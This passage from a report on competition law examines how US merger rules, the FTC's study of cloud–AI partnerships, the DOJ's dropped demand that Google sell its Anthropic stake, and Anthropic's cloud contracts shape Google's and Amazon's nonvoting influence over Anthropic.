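The King's Speech of May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill to carry out these plans, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. The government had not yet formally responded to the consultation. The official page for the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* is now marked as dating from the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", so the final law may differ from the proposals. The most important detail for Amazon and Google is whether the list includes dependence on a supplier,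 the most plausible way for an investor without votes to have material influence over Anthropic.

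## US merger law and the FTC's study of AI partnerships

In the UK, the CMA could not judge whether a stake harmed competition until it had found at least material influence. US antitrust agencies can challenge a share purchase in court without showing any control. But they may not learn of the purchase beforehand, because the duty to notify them depends on whether the shares carry the right to vote for directors. Google and Amazon could therefore buy billions of dollars of nonvoting stock in Anthropic without a US merger filing, and an agency could still sue over the purchases years later.

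### When an investor has to notify the agencies

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing certain large deals. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate. In 2026, deals worth less than about $134 million are exempt. Google's $10 billion purchase at Anthropic's listing was about 75 times that threshold.

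A purchase of stock requires notice only if the stock is a voting security. A letter published by the FTC quotes the definition, which covers securities that "at present or upon conversion" entitle the holder to vote for directors. A loan that can convert into voting stock therefore counts as a voting security even before it converts. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities* (1978) exempts the purchase of such a loan from this requirement, whatever its value.

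The filing comes later, if at all. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conversion and acquisition*, a conversion counts as a new acquisition, so the investor has to go through the process before it gets its votes:

1. The investor buys a note that can become voting stock, without filing.
2. Before converting, it works out whether the voting stock would be worth more than the threshold.
3. If so, and if the two companies meet the act's other conditions, the investor files. This starts the waiting period, and the company has 15 days to file its own part.
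4. The investor converts once the period ends, unless the agencies demand more information or go to court.

| What the investor buys | Notice at purchase | Notice later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting stock | Yes, if the deal is large enough and no exemption applies | Possibly, if the stake grows |
| A note or stock that the holder can convert into voting stock | No | Before conversion, if the voting stock would be worth enough |
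| A note convertible only into nonvoting stock | No | No, because conversion brings no vote |
| Stock with no vote for directors | No | Probably, if the same holder is about to gain that vote |

Amazon's remaining notes convert only into Class N stock, so Amazon can convert them without notifying the agencies. Amazon or Google would probably have to file before Class N shares it still held could gain votes, which would give the agencies a chance to object. When Amazon sells its shares, they become voting stock in the buyer's hands, so any duty to file falls on the buyer. Someone who buys a small number on the stock market does not have to file.

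An investor can also buy up to 10% of a company's voting stock without notifying the antitrust agencies if it buys solely as an investment. The agencies have long treated a competitor's purchase as inconsistent with that purpose. Google and Amazon would therefore struggle to use this exemption for Anthropic stock even if their stakes were smaller.

FTC staff answer lawyers' questions about these rules informally. According to a lawyer's letter published by the FTC, staff agreed that one company's preferred stock was not a voting security because its holder had no present right to vote for directors, even though the stock carried votes on mergers, asset sales and new debt. Microsoft's stock in OpenAI Group PBC seems to fit this description, since it probably carries some votes but none to elect directors.

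OpenAI's business was an LLC until October 2025, so different filing rules applied. A buyer has to file a merger notification for a stake in an LLC only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or of the assets if the company dissolves.

Stock labeled nonvoting can still require a filing. In 2001, a lawyer asked the FTC's staff about nonvoting shares whose holder already had a contractual right to choose a majority of the board. The staff replied that the shares counted as voting securities for as long as the right existed. None of the three cloud companies is known to have such a right.

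Some securities are designed with the filing rules in mind. Another letter to the FTC describes preferred stock that an investor could pay for at once, but that would gain the right to vote for directors only some time after the purchase, or after the merger waiting period if a filing was necessary.

Large technology companies make many purchases that they don't have to report. The FTC's 2025 staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* cites an earlier study of 616 such transactions by Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. Of these, 94 exceeded the size threshold, so they must have gone unreported for some other reason.

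### Liability without a filing

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits a company from buying "the whole or any part" of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It sets no minimum percentage and does not exempt nonvoting stock. Under the notification law, failing to act on a deal does not prevent the agencies from suing later.

US merger law exempts stock bought "solely for investment", as long as the owner does not use it "by voting or otherwise" to lessen competition. An investor without votes has a better claim to this exemption, but "or otherwise" covers other kinds of pressure. An investor that bought its stake partly to win the company's business would also find it hard to qualify.

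In the leading case on partial stakes, a supplier owned part of its customer. Between 1917 and 1919, the chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors. By the late 1940s it supplied roughly two-thirds of GM's paint and other finishes. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court held that du Pont had violated section 7, because the stake had helped it win GM's business at the expense of rival suppliers.

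The Court did not require proof that du Pont controlled GM. It also rejected du Pont's claim that it had bought the stock solely for investment. In 1917, du Pont's treasurer had predicted that the stake would bring the company GM's business in paint, varnish and artificial leather. The government sued about 30 years after the purchase, whereas the CMA has four months to act.

A trial judge then let du Pont keep its GM stock but gave the stock's votes to du Pont's shareholders. In 1961, the Supreme Court found this inadequate and ordered du Pont to give up the stock. It reasoned that du Pont's shareholders would vote in ways that encouraged GM to favor du Pont. Nobody votes the Class N shares that Google and Amazon hold, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a stake with no votes at all would be lawful.

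In 2005, a federal appeals court ruled that a stake can lessen competition without giving its owner control. Dairy Farmers of America, a milk cooperative, had half-interests in two dairies that competed to supply schools in Kentucky and Tennessee. After the Justice Department sued, the cooperative made its interest in one of them nonvoting. The court let the case go ahead anyway, and the cooperative later agreed to give up that interest.

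The Justice Department has also limited the size of a nonvoting stake. In 2003, the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision was buying a radio company while it owned about 30% of one of that company's competitors. To settle the government's case, Univision agreed to exchange that stake for nonvoting stock with limited rights and to reduce it in stages to 10%. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic and Amazon's 14.6% stake both exceed 10%, but that figure was negotiated for one deal and is not a general legal limit.

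### How a silent stake can weaken competition

The agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines describe three ways in which a minority stake can harm competition. The investor may influence the company, may have less reason to compete with it, and may see its confidential information. Making the stake nonvoting reduces the investor's influence but does little about the other two.

In a 2000 article, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop distinguished an investor's financial interest in a rival from its control over that rival. They explained that a silent stake, one without control, can still make the investor compete less hard, because the investor gets back part of the profit it loses to the rival.

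Suppose Google earns $100 a year in profit from a customer that uses its Gemini model, and Anthropic would earn the same from that customer. If the customer switches to Claude, Google loses $100 a year. But Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so $13.40 of Anthropic's extra profit belongs to Google, and its net loss is $86.60. This holds even if Anthropic pays no dividend, since profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders.

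Many customers who leave Gemini will choose something other than Claude. Suppose Google raises its price and loses ten of these customers, three of them to Claude. It loses $1,000 and gets back 3 × $13.40 = $40.20, or about 4%. The general formula is:

share of lost profit returned = stake × fraction of lost customers who go to the rival × (rival's profit per customer ÷ investor's profit per customer)

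A return of 4% can still change a close decision. If the higher price brings in an extra $970 from the customers who stay, Google would be $30 worse off without its stake but $10.20 better off with it, so the stake gives Google a reason to raise the price.

Through its shares alone, Amazon would recover $14.60 of each $100 it lost to Claude. The effect on its incentives is probably larger, because its unconverted notes gain value almost in step with Anthropic's stock. Counting those notes, Amazon's interest is closer to 23.6%.

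Anthropic's incentives don't change in the same way, because it owns no part of Google and gains nothing when a customer leaves Claude for Gemini. To make Anthropic compete less hard, Google would need influence over its decisions.

O'Brien and Salop extended a standard measure of market concentration to show how much control matters. The standard index adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares, so it is higher when a few companies dominate. If two companies with market shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*. If one only buys a fraction *s* of the other, the modified index rises by:

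- *s* × *ab* if the stake is silent;
- (*s* + 1/*s*) × *ab* if the stake gives the buyer complete control.

The table below applies these formulas to Google and Anthropic, on the hypothetical assumption that each has 25% of the market.

| Google's position | Increase in the index |
| --- | --- |
| 13.4% of Anthropic, with no influence | About 84 |
| 100% of Anthropic | 1,250 |
| 13.4% of Anthropic, with complete control | About 4,750 |

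In this model, control with a small stake is worse for competition than a full merger. If Google could order Anthropic to raise its prices, Google would bear only 13.4% of Anthropic's losses but keep all the extra profit from Gemini. Taking away control removes about 98% of that increase.

The 2023 guidelines generally presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the standard concentration index by more than 100 points in an already concentrated market. The silent stake raises it by just under 100 here, but that result depends on the assumed market shares. The model also assumes that the companies sell similar products and compete mainly on quantity, which only roughly describes the AI industry.

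### Shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally prohibits one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions where their competing sales are small. An agency doesn't have to prove that the overlap did any harm. The rule doesn't depend on stock ownership, so an investor with nonvoting shares and a board seat could still violate it. Google and Amazon have no seats on Anthropic's board.

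FTC staff noted that one person had served on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, citing a March 2023 news report that the investor Reid Hoffman was leaving OpenAI's board to avoid potential conflicts of interest. Hoffman did not represent Microsoft on OpenAI's board, since Microsoft never used its right to appoint a director.

Staff did not say whether this overlap was illegal. For most of Hoffman's time on both boards, OpenAI sold little that competed with Microsoft's products. ChatGPT came out only about three months before he left.

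Section 8 mentions directors and officers but not nonvoting observers, so it is less clear whether it applied to the observer role that Microsoft gave up in July 2024. According to the FTC report, Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI after giving up the role, and there would be regular stakeholder meetings.

### What the FTC study described

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about the same three partnerships the CMA examined. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand written answers and reports from companies without a specific law enforcement purpose. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wanted to know whether the cloud companies required cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their money, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024).

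In its orders, the FTC asked for the contracts, including any side letters, and for documents showing each company's influence over its partner's products, prices and hiring. The companies sent information until September 2024, and the FTC published its staff's report on January 17, 2025.

The FTC noted in a blog post that the three partnerships had by then involved more than $20 billion of investment. Its staff relied on public figures of $13.75 billion for Microsoft, $8 billion for Amazon and $2.55 billion for Google. Microsoft's total included a reported $750 million from October 2024. Staff also cited a news report that Microsoft's profit from OpenAI was capped at $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion commitment.

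To protect trade secrets, FTC staff combined or anonymized much of the information they collected. Their report often refers to "at least one" partnership, so readers usually can't tell whether a particular right applied to Anthropic or OpenAI.

#### Equity and control

All three cloud companies had significant equity or rights to profits, and the partnerships gave them ways to share in the labs' revenue. Some of the companies' documents described buying the lab outright as a possibility, while others were less favorable to the idea.

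At least one partnership included consultation rights, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff thought the cloud companies could use these rights to influence the labs, but found that they had used them to varying degrees.

Under the strictest term in the report, at least one lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those on its own service. It could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or attract customers by keeping substantially better models for its own service. Even shareholders with votes don't normally have a say in such decisions.

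Multiple partnerships also restricted the lab's ability to share certain benefits with other cloud providers. The labs had promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. One cloud company listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. That list resembles the du Pont treasurer's prediction about GM and would make it harder for the company to argue that it bought its stake solely for investment.

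Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it did not make sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. This is the most direct evidence in the FTC's report that a stake might weaken competition from the investor. But the report does not name the company, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell AI models of their own.

#### Possible harms

FTC staff listed three areas to watch. One was that the partnerships might make it harder for other AI developers to get computing capacity and skilled workers. In a 2023 document, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Another document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate amount of scarce capacity.

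The partnerships might also make it expensive for a lab to change cloud providers. The lab has spending commitments to its current provider and may have to rewrite software for different chips. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

The last concern was that the cloud companies could use confidential information to compete with their partners. At least one could see its partner's weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. At least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the other company, and a respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. Google and Amazon could learn a lot about a lab this way without votes or an observer on its board.

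The report is a market study, and staff did not decide whether any cloud company had acquired control of a lab, broken the law or harmed competition. To judge the effect on competition, they would have needed evidence from companies outside the partnerships, and they described that analysis as beyond the report's scope.

### Ferguson and Holyoak

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish the report, but the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to its section on possible harms. Each joined the other's statement. In the FTC's announcement, Khan warned that such partnerships could lock in startups, deprive them of important inputs and reveal sensitive information.

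Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He advised readers to skip the section on possible harms or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He also warned that heavy regulation could strangle a new technology.

But Ferguson shared much of Khan's concern about control. He thought AI might be the most significant challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant, and he wanted the FTC to keep them from controlling AI innovators to blunt that threat. President Trump made him the agency's chair three days later.

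In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak wrote that the report left no doubt about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers restricted free speech.

### What has happened since

Law firms were unsure what the new administration would do with the study. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) treated the report and the two statements as a guide to future cases. Seven months later, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the report's significance uncertain.

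Neither agency is publicly known to have sued under section 7 over any of the three partnerships. For a time, the Justice Department asked the judge in its search case to make Google sell its Anthropic stake. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. In March 2025 it reported that the investigation was continuing under Ferguson.

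In a separate investigation of AI safety, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, 2026 (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). That investigation does not concern Google's and Amazon's stakes in the company.

Khan criticized those stakes again when Anthropic listed in November 2026. She told Axios, in remarks that Lichtenberg quotes, that they created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

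Anthropic acknowledges some of these conflicts in its prospectus, warning that cloud providers may put the computing needs of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", ahead of its own. But it has maintained since 2024 that its investors and partners do not make its corporate governance less independent. When the FTC published its study, Microsoft replied that its partnership had enabled one of the world's most successful AI startups.

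At least one cloud company has argued publicly that its investment was separate from the lab's cloud spending because different teams negotiated them. The FTC's staff were skeptical because internal documents suggested that more than one of the companies saw the two as linked.

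## The proposal to make Google sell its Anthropic stake

From November 2024 to March 2025, the Justice Department sought a federal court order making Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Because the request was part of a lawsuit about internet search, the government had to persuade the judge that a sale would help restore competition in search, but did not have to show that Google had broken the law by buying the stock.

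### How a search case reached AI investments

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general internet search and in search text ads. For more than a decade, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default.

Mehta then had to choose a remedy, just as people were starting to ask chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine. No witness at the first trial testified that chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in April 2025 put chatbots at the center of the case, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). In that opinion, Mehta names Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity as chatbots that people use in this way.

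The government feared that Google would keep its monopoly by controlling whatever came after search engines. It relied on earlier court decisions that let a judge extend remedies to related markets and prevent future monopolies, as well as ban the illegal conduct.

### What Google would have had to sell

The government's first full proposal, filed on November 20, 2024, would have barred Google from owning or acquiring "any investment or interest" in several kinds of company. The Justice Department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Proposed Final Judgment* (2024) lists rivals in search and search ads, companies that distribute search engines, and rival "query-based AI" products. Anthropic's Claude seems to fit the last description because it answers users' queries. Bloomberg reported that the government intended to cover the Anthropic stake, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Proposal in Antitrust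 Case Aims to Undo Google-Anthropic Partnership*.

Google would have had to disclose these holdings, immediately stop using them to discourage competing products, and sell them within six months. (Elsewhere, the same summary says Google would have to sell "immediately", which is hard to reconcile with six months.) Google would also have needed government approval before investing in, collaborating with or buying a search competitor.

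The phrase "any investment or interest" covers both voting and nonvoting stock, with no exception for small stakes. The proposal therefore treated Google's 14% of Anthropic, which came with no votes and no board seat, the same as a controlling stake. In the 2003 Univision case, by contrast, the Justice Department let the broadcaster keep a 10% stake in a competitor as long as it was nonvoting.

### Why a passive stake might matter

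The government argued that Google's "financial entanglements" with current or future rivals could undermine the rest of the remedy. It wanted Google to share search data and stop paying for default placement so that new competitors could grow. If Google owned part of those competitors, they might have less incentive to challenge it.

A nonvoting stake gives Google some reason to compete less hard against Anthropic, but it doesn't give Anthropic a reason to compete less hard against Google. For this argument to hold, Google would need some way other than voting to discourage Anthropic from competing in search.

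Google could most plausibly influence an AI lab through the prospect of more money. A lab that hopes Google will help pay for its next model might hesitate to build a direct competitor to Google Search. Making Google sell the shares it already owned would not remove that incentive. The limits on new investments would have done more to reduce it, but they would also have cut off a source of funding for the lab.

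The stake probably had little effect on Google's incentives. Suppose Google earns $100 a year from a person's searches, then that person switches to Claude and Anthropic earns $30 a year from them. Google's 14% share of that $30 is $4.20, so Google still loses $95.80 and has nearly as much reason to keep the customer as it would without the stake.

On November 19, 2024, one day before the US proposal, the CMA found that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic. The two positions are compatible, because the CMA asked whether Google could influence Anthropic's policy at that time, while the US government wanted to prevent Google from weakening possible competitors over the next decade.

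### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic was not a party to the case, but on February 14, 2025, it asked to take part as an amicus curiae, an outsider that offers a judge information or arguments. The docket for *United States of America et al v. Google LLC* in the US District Court for the District of Columbia shows that Anthropic also submitted a declaration by co-founder Tom Brown. The public version of the declaration is redacted.

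The legal news service MLex (2025) reported that Anthropic told the court the proposal had "blindsided" it, and described Google as a minority investor with nonvoting shares, no board representation and no exclusive rights to Anthropic's products. Google, which had called the government's overall plan "radical", took no position on Anthropic's request to participate.

Among other objections, Anthropic warned that a "forced, expedited sale" could depress its market value and make it harder to raise money, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*. Buyers who know that an owner has to sell within six months will offer less, and other investors might use that lower price to value Anthropic in its next funding round. The money from the sale would go to Google, so a low price would not take cash from Anthropic directly.

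This was a reasonable worry for a private company that needed to raise money often. Google would have been offering billions of dollars of Anthropic stock to some of the same investors whom Anthropic was asking for money.

Anthropic also argued that the sale would weaken it and so increase the market power of its much larger rivals. This would create "the very injury to competition" that the government wanted to address, Anthropic said in a passage quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025). It said OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini would gain an "unjustified windfall".

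The point about Gemini is a problem for the government, since a remedy against Google should not make Google stronger in AI. But the point leaves out one benefit of a sale. Google would have slightly more reason to compete hard against Claude once it no longer shared in Anthropic's profits.

Anthropic's best legal argument was that Google's AI investments "were never part of this case", as MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle* reports. The government had proved that Google used contracts to shut out other search engines, but it had not tried to prove that Google had done anything wrong by investing in AI companies.

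In reply, the government did not object to a brief from Anthropic, but it opposed Brown's declaration as too late because it had raised the possibility of a forced separation in October 2024. It also argued that it would need to question Brown and obtain more documents from Anthropic, and that it could not practically do so before the April hearing.

### The government drops the sale

On March 7, 2025, the government withdrew its demand that Google sell its AI stakes. The Justice Department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) attributes the change to evidence that emerged as both sides prepared for the hearing. That evidence indicated a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space".

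The department didn't say in that explanation what the evidence was, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's objections mattered. A new administration had also taken office since the first proposal. But the government still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, so it had not simply become more lenient toward Google.

The revised proposal let Google keep its existing AI investments but required advance notice of new ones. The department said it was still concerned about Google using its "sizable capital" to influence AI companies. The revision fit the problem better than the original proposal because it focused on money Google might offer next instead of the shares it already had.

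Advance notice would have filled a gap, because ordinary US merger rules let Google buy nonvoting stock without telling the antitrust agencies. The revised proposal also covered collaborations with search competitors, which could include deals that involve no stock. With notice, the government could have reviewed a deal beforehand, though it would presumably still have had to go to court to stop one.

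Anthropic opposed this version too. In a filing described by the Reuters reporter Jody Godoy, it argued that advance notice would be a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies and would probably deter such investments altogether. This seems overstated, since large companies routinely notify the agencies of deals and wait for a response. Even so, a delay that would barely affect a larger company could hurt a small lab that is running out of money.

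The government then argued that Anthropic's request to participate was moot. It dismissed Anthropic's interest in more money from Google as a "highly speculative and generalized hope", according to MLex's *Anthropic intervention bid in US DOJ's Google search case 'moot,' agency says* (2025).

Mehta denied the request on April 3. His reason, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case* (2025), was that neither company had indicated that Google wished to make a future investment in Anthropic. Google was reportedly planning to invest another $750 million that September, so Mehta presumably meant investments beyond those already agreed.

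The government dropped its proposal to force a sale before the hearing began, so Mehta never ruled on it. Anthropic warned that a sale would do damage, but that prediction remains untested, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome.

### What the judge ordered

Mehta also rejected the notice requirement in his opinion of September 2, 2025, writing in his summary of the decision that the requirement "bears no relationship to Google's anticompetitive conduct".

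| | November 2024 proposal | March 2025 proposal | September 2025 ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's existing AI stakes | Sell within six months | Keep | Keep |
| New AI investments | Banned, or allowed only with government approval | Allowed after advance notice | Allowed without any special notice |
| Chrome browser | Sell | Sell | Keep |

A forced sale of Google's Anthropic stake would probably have failed for the same reason as the proposed sale of Chrome. Mehta thought the government had "overreached" in asking for the Chrome sale, because Google had not used the browser to impose any illegal restraint. Google's Anthropic shares had even less to do with the search contracts, and Google had owned them for less than two years when he ruled against the company in 2024.

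In its March 2025 filing, the government quoted the Supreme Court's 1961 du Pont decision for the principle that judges should resolve doubts about a remedy in the government's favor. But du Pont had broken the law by buying General Motors stock, so selling the stock was the obvious remedy. The Google case lacked that link between the violation and the stock, because Google had broken the law through contracts with companies like Apple.

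Mehta agreed that his order should cover some AI products. Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, and it must share some search data with qualifying competitors. After more argument over the details, the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued the final judgment and another opinion in December 2025. The judgment had to be consistent with the September ruling, which left Google free to invest in AI companies without telling the government first.

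In April 2026, a year after Mehta doubted that Google would invest again, Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic. The government's revised proposal would have required Google to give notice of that deal.

Anthropic had stressed that Google's shares were nonvoting, but neither the government nor Mehta cited voting rights in explaining their decisions. The government dropped its proposal to force a sale because a sale might harm the AI industry, and Mehta refused the notice requirement because it was unrelated to Google's offense. The case therefore gives little reason to think that nonvoting stock would be safe in a lawsuit about the investment itself.

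### The appeals

Google appealed on January 16, 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals on February 3, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports. Google wants the appeals court in Washington to overturn the finding that it is an illegal monopolist. It mainly argues that "competition on the merits" never violates antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

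The government wants harsher remedies. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), it mainly objects to the decision that let Google keep sharing its search ad revenue with Apple and others. The states similarly want the court to stop Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones.

The two sides jointly asked the court to hear oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not yet scheduled them when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on October 21. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027.

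The appeals are unlikely to revive the proposed sale of the Anthropic stake, because an appeals court does not normally grant a remedy that the government withdrew before the hearing. If the court sent the case back to Mehta for tougher measures, the government could again ask for advance notice of AI investments. If Google won on the main question, the whole remedy would be overturned.

### A sale in 2025 and a sale now

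A forced sale would be much larger today than when the government proposed it. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so Google's 14% stake was worth about $8.6 billion. Google's 13.4% stake was worth about 17 times as much at the offering price in November 2026.

| | March 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of Anthropic | $61.5 billion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Google's stake | 14% | 13.4% |
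| Value of Google's stake | About $8.6 billion | About $147 billion |
| Google's loss if it had to sell 10% below that value | About $0.9 billion | About $14.7 billion |

Google owns about 1.77 billion Anthropic shares, over one and a half times as many as Anthropic sold in its public offering. To sell them evenly over six months, Google would have to find buyers for about 14 million shares, worth almost $1.2 billion, every trading day.

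But Anthropic is less vulnerable to such a sale than it was in 2025. Its shares now trade publicly, so Google could sell gradually to many investors instead of looking for a few very rich ones. Anthropic also has far more cash after its listing and could wait for the share price to recover before raising more. A large sale would still hurt its other shareholders and employees if it pushed the price down.

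A forced sale would also have cost Google most of its eventual profit. Alphabet has since reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on Anthropic. Google's whole stake was worth about $8.6 billion in March 2025, so more than 90% of that gain came later.

The effect of a sale on control of Anthropic would depend on who bought the shares. In 2025, Amazon would have been an obvious buyer, and a sale to Amazon would have moved the stake from one cloud company to another. Today, the shares would generally become voting stock if an outside buyer acquired them. Making Google sell its passive stake could therefore create a large new block of votes, unless Google had to sell to many separate buyers.

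## Influence through cloud contracts and funding

Google would have remained one of Anthropic's main suppliers even if a court had made it sell its shares. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent computing capacity to Anthropic and sell its models to their own cloud customers. Google and Amazon have also promised the company more money. Anthropic published many of the terms when it went public, so outsiders can now estimate how much power an investor could have without voting rights.

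### Computing capacity

Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Its contracts with the three clouds require it to pay minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity. The figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
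| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |

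Together, the minimums average about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. For example, if the minimum for some period were $10 billion and Anthropic used only $7 billion of capacity, it would still owe the other $3 billion. Moving that $3 billion of work to another cloud would mean paying for it twice, so until Anthropic reached the minimum, a rival would have to offer capacity almost free to win the work. The contracts therefore keep a lot of Anthropic's computing at Google and Amazon for years without either company needing to make threats.

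Google and Amazon can't easily withhold capacity they have agreed to deliver, because a serious breach could let Anthropic end the whole contract. They have much more freedom over capacity that Anthropic hasn't bought yet, and Anthropic has repeatedly needed more than it planned. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling for deals with SpaceX, Google and others after unexpected demand for its Claude Code and Cowork products.

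There is some evidence that cloud providers have been reluctant to sell computing capacity to Anthropic. *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀* (張, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had trouble buying enough from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a rival. This account is secondhand, and the providers may simply have been short of chips.

Google's chips strengthen its position beyond its cloud contract. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity that uses TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for delivery from 2028 to 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for it, on top of the minimums in the table. Other companies will also supply this capacity, but all of it depends on Google's chips.

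The fixed bills could also give the cloud providers power over Anthropic if its business weakened. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If enough of them left, Anthropic might have to ask Google and Amazon for easier terms. They could lawfully refuse, or agree in exchange for something else.

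### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Many businesses buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Lichtenberg reports that sales through these companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, or about $14.6 billion, up from 11% in 2023.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the percentage at 48% in the first half of the year and implies that it fell to roughly 40% in the third quarter.

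Cloud providers keep a fee on each marketplace sale. In 2025 the fee averaged about 16 cents per dollar at Amazon and Google, according to a Reuters estimate cited in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. It may be much higher now. Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and that increase alone equals about 35 cents per dollar of its roughly $7.8 billion in marketplace sales.

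Amazon and Google also collect customer payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, they were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. A dispute or delay could leave Anthropic waiting for cash even after its customers had paid.

Cloud companies also get information from running their marketplaces. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the clouds have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same businesses, so it could use this information to undercut Anthropic's offers. It isn't clear from the public terms whether Google's Gemini sales staff can see those prices.

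A cloud company could pressure Anthropic by promoting its own models more heavily or taking longer to add Claude's new features. 張 reports that Anthropic was unhappy with how slowly Amazon's engineers added features to Bedrock, though slow engineering is not evidence of deliberate pressure.

Anthropic has some protection because customers can buy Claude directly or through another cloud. If Amazon made Claude worse on Bedrock, it would lose fees and might lose customers to Google. But changing suppliers is inconvenient for a large business that has already approved Amazon's contracts and security. Anthropic's published figures, as reported, don't divide marketplace revenue among the three clouds, so it is unclear how much any one of them could damage Anthropic.

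### Money tied to milestones

Up to $30 billion of Google's April 2026 commitment was to come later. Amazon agreed that month to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*.

Zinner found that the October filing listed only $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon as further funding. Google had probably paid the missing $10 billion by then, and Amazon the missing $5 billion, since those amounts fit their reported total investments before the listing. Google's purchase at the listing then used up another $10 billion of its commitment.

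| | Google | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probably still available | $10 billion | $15 billion |
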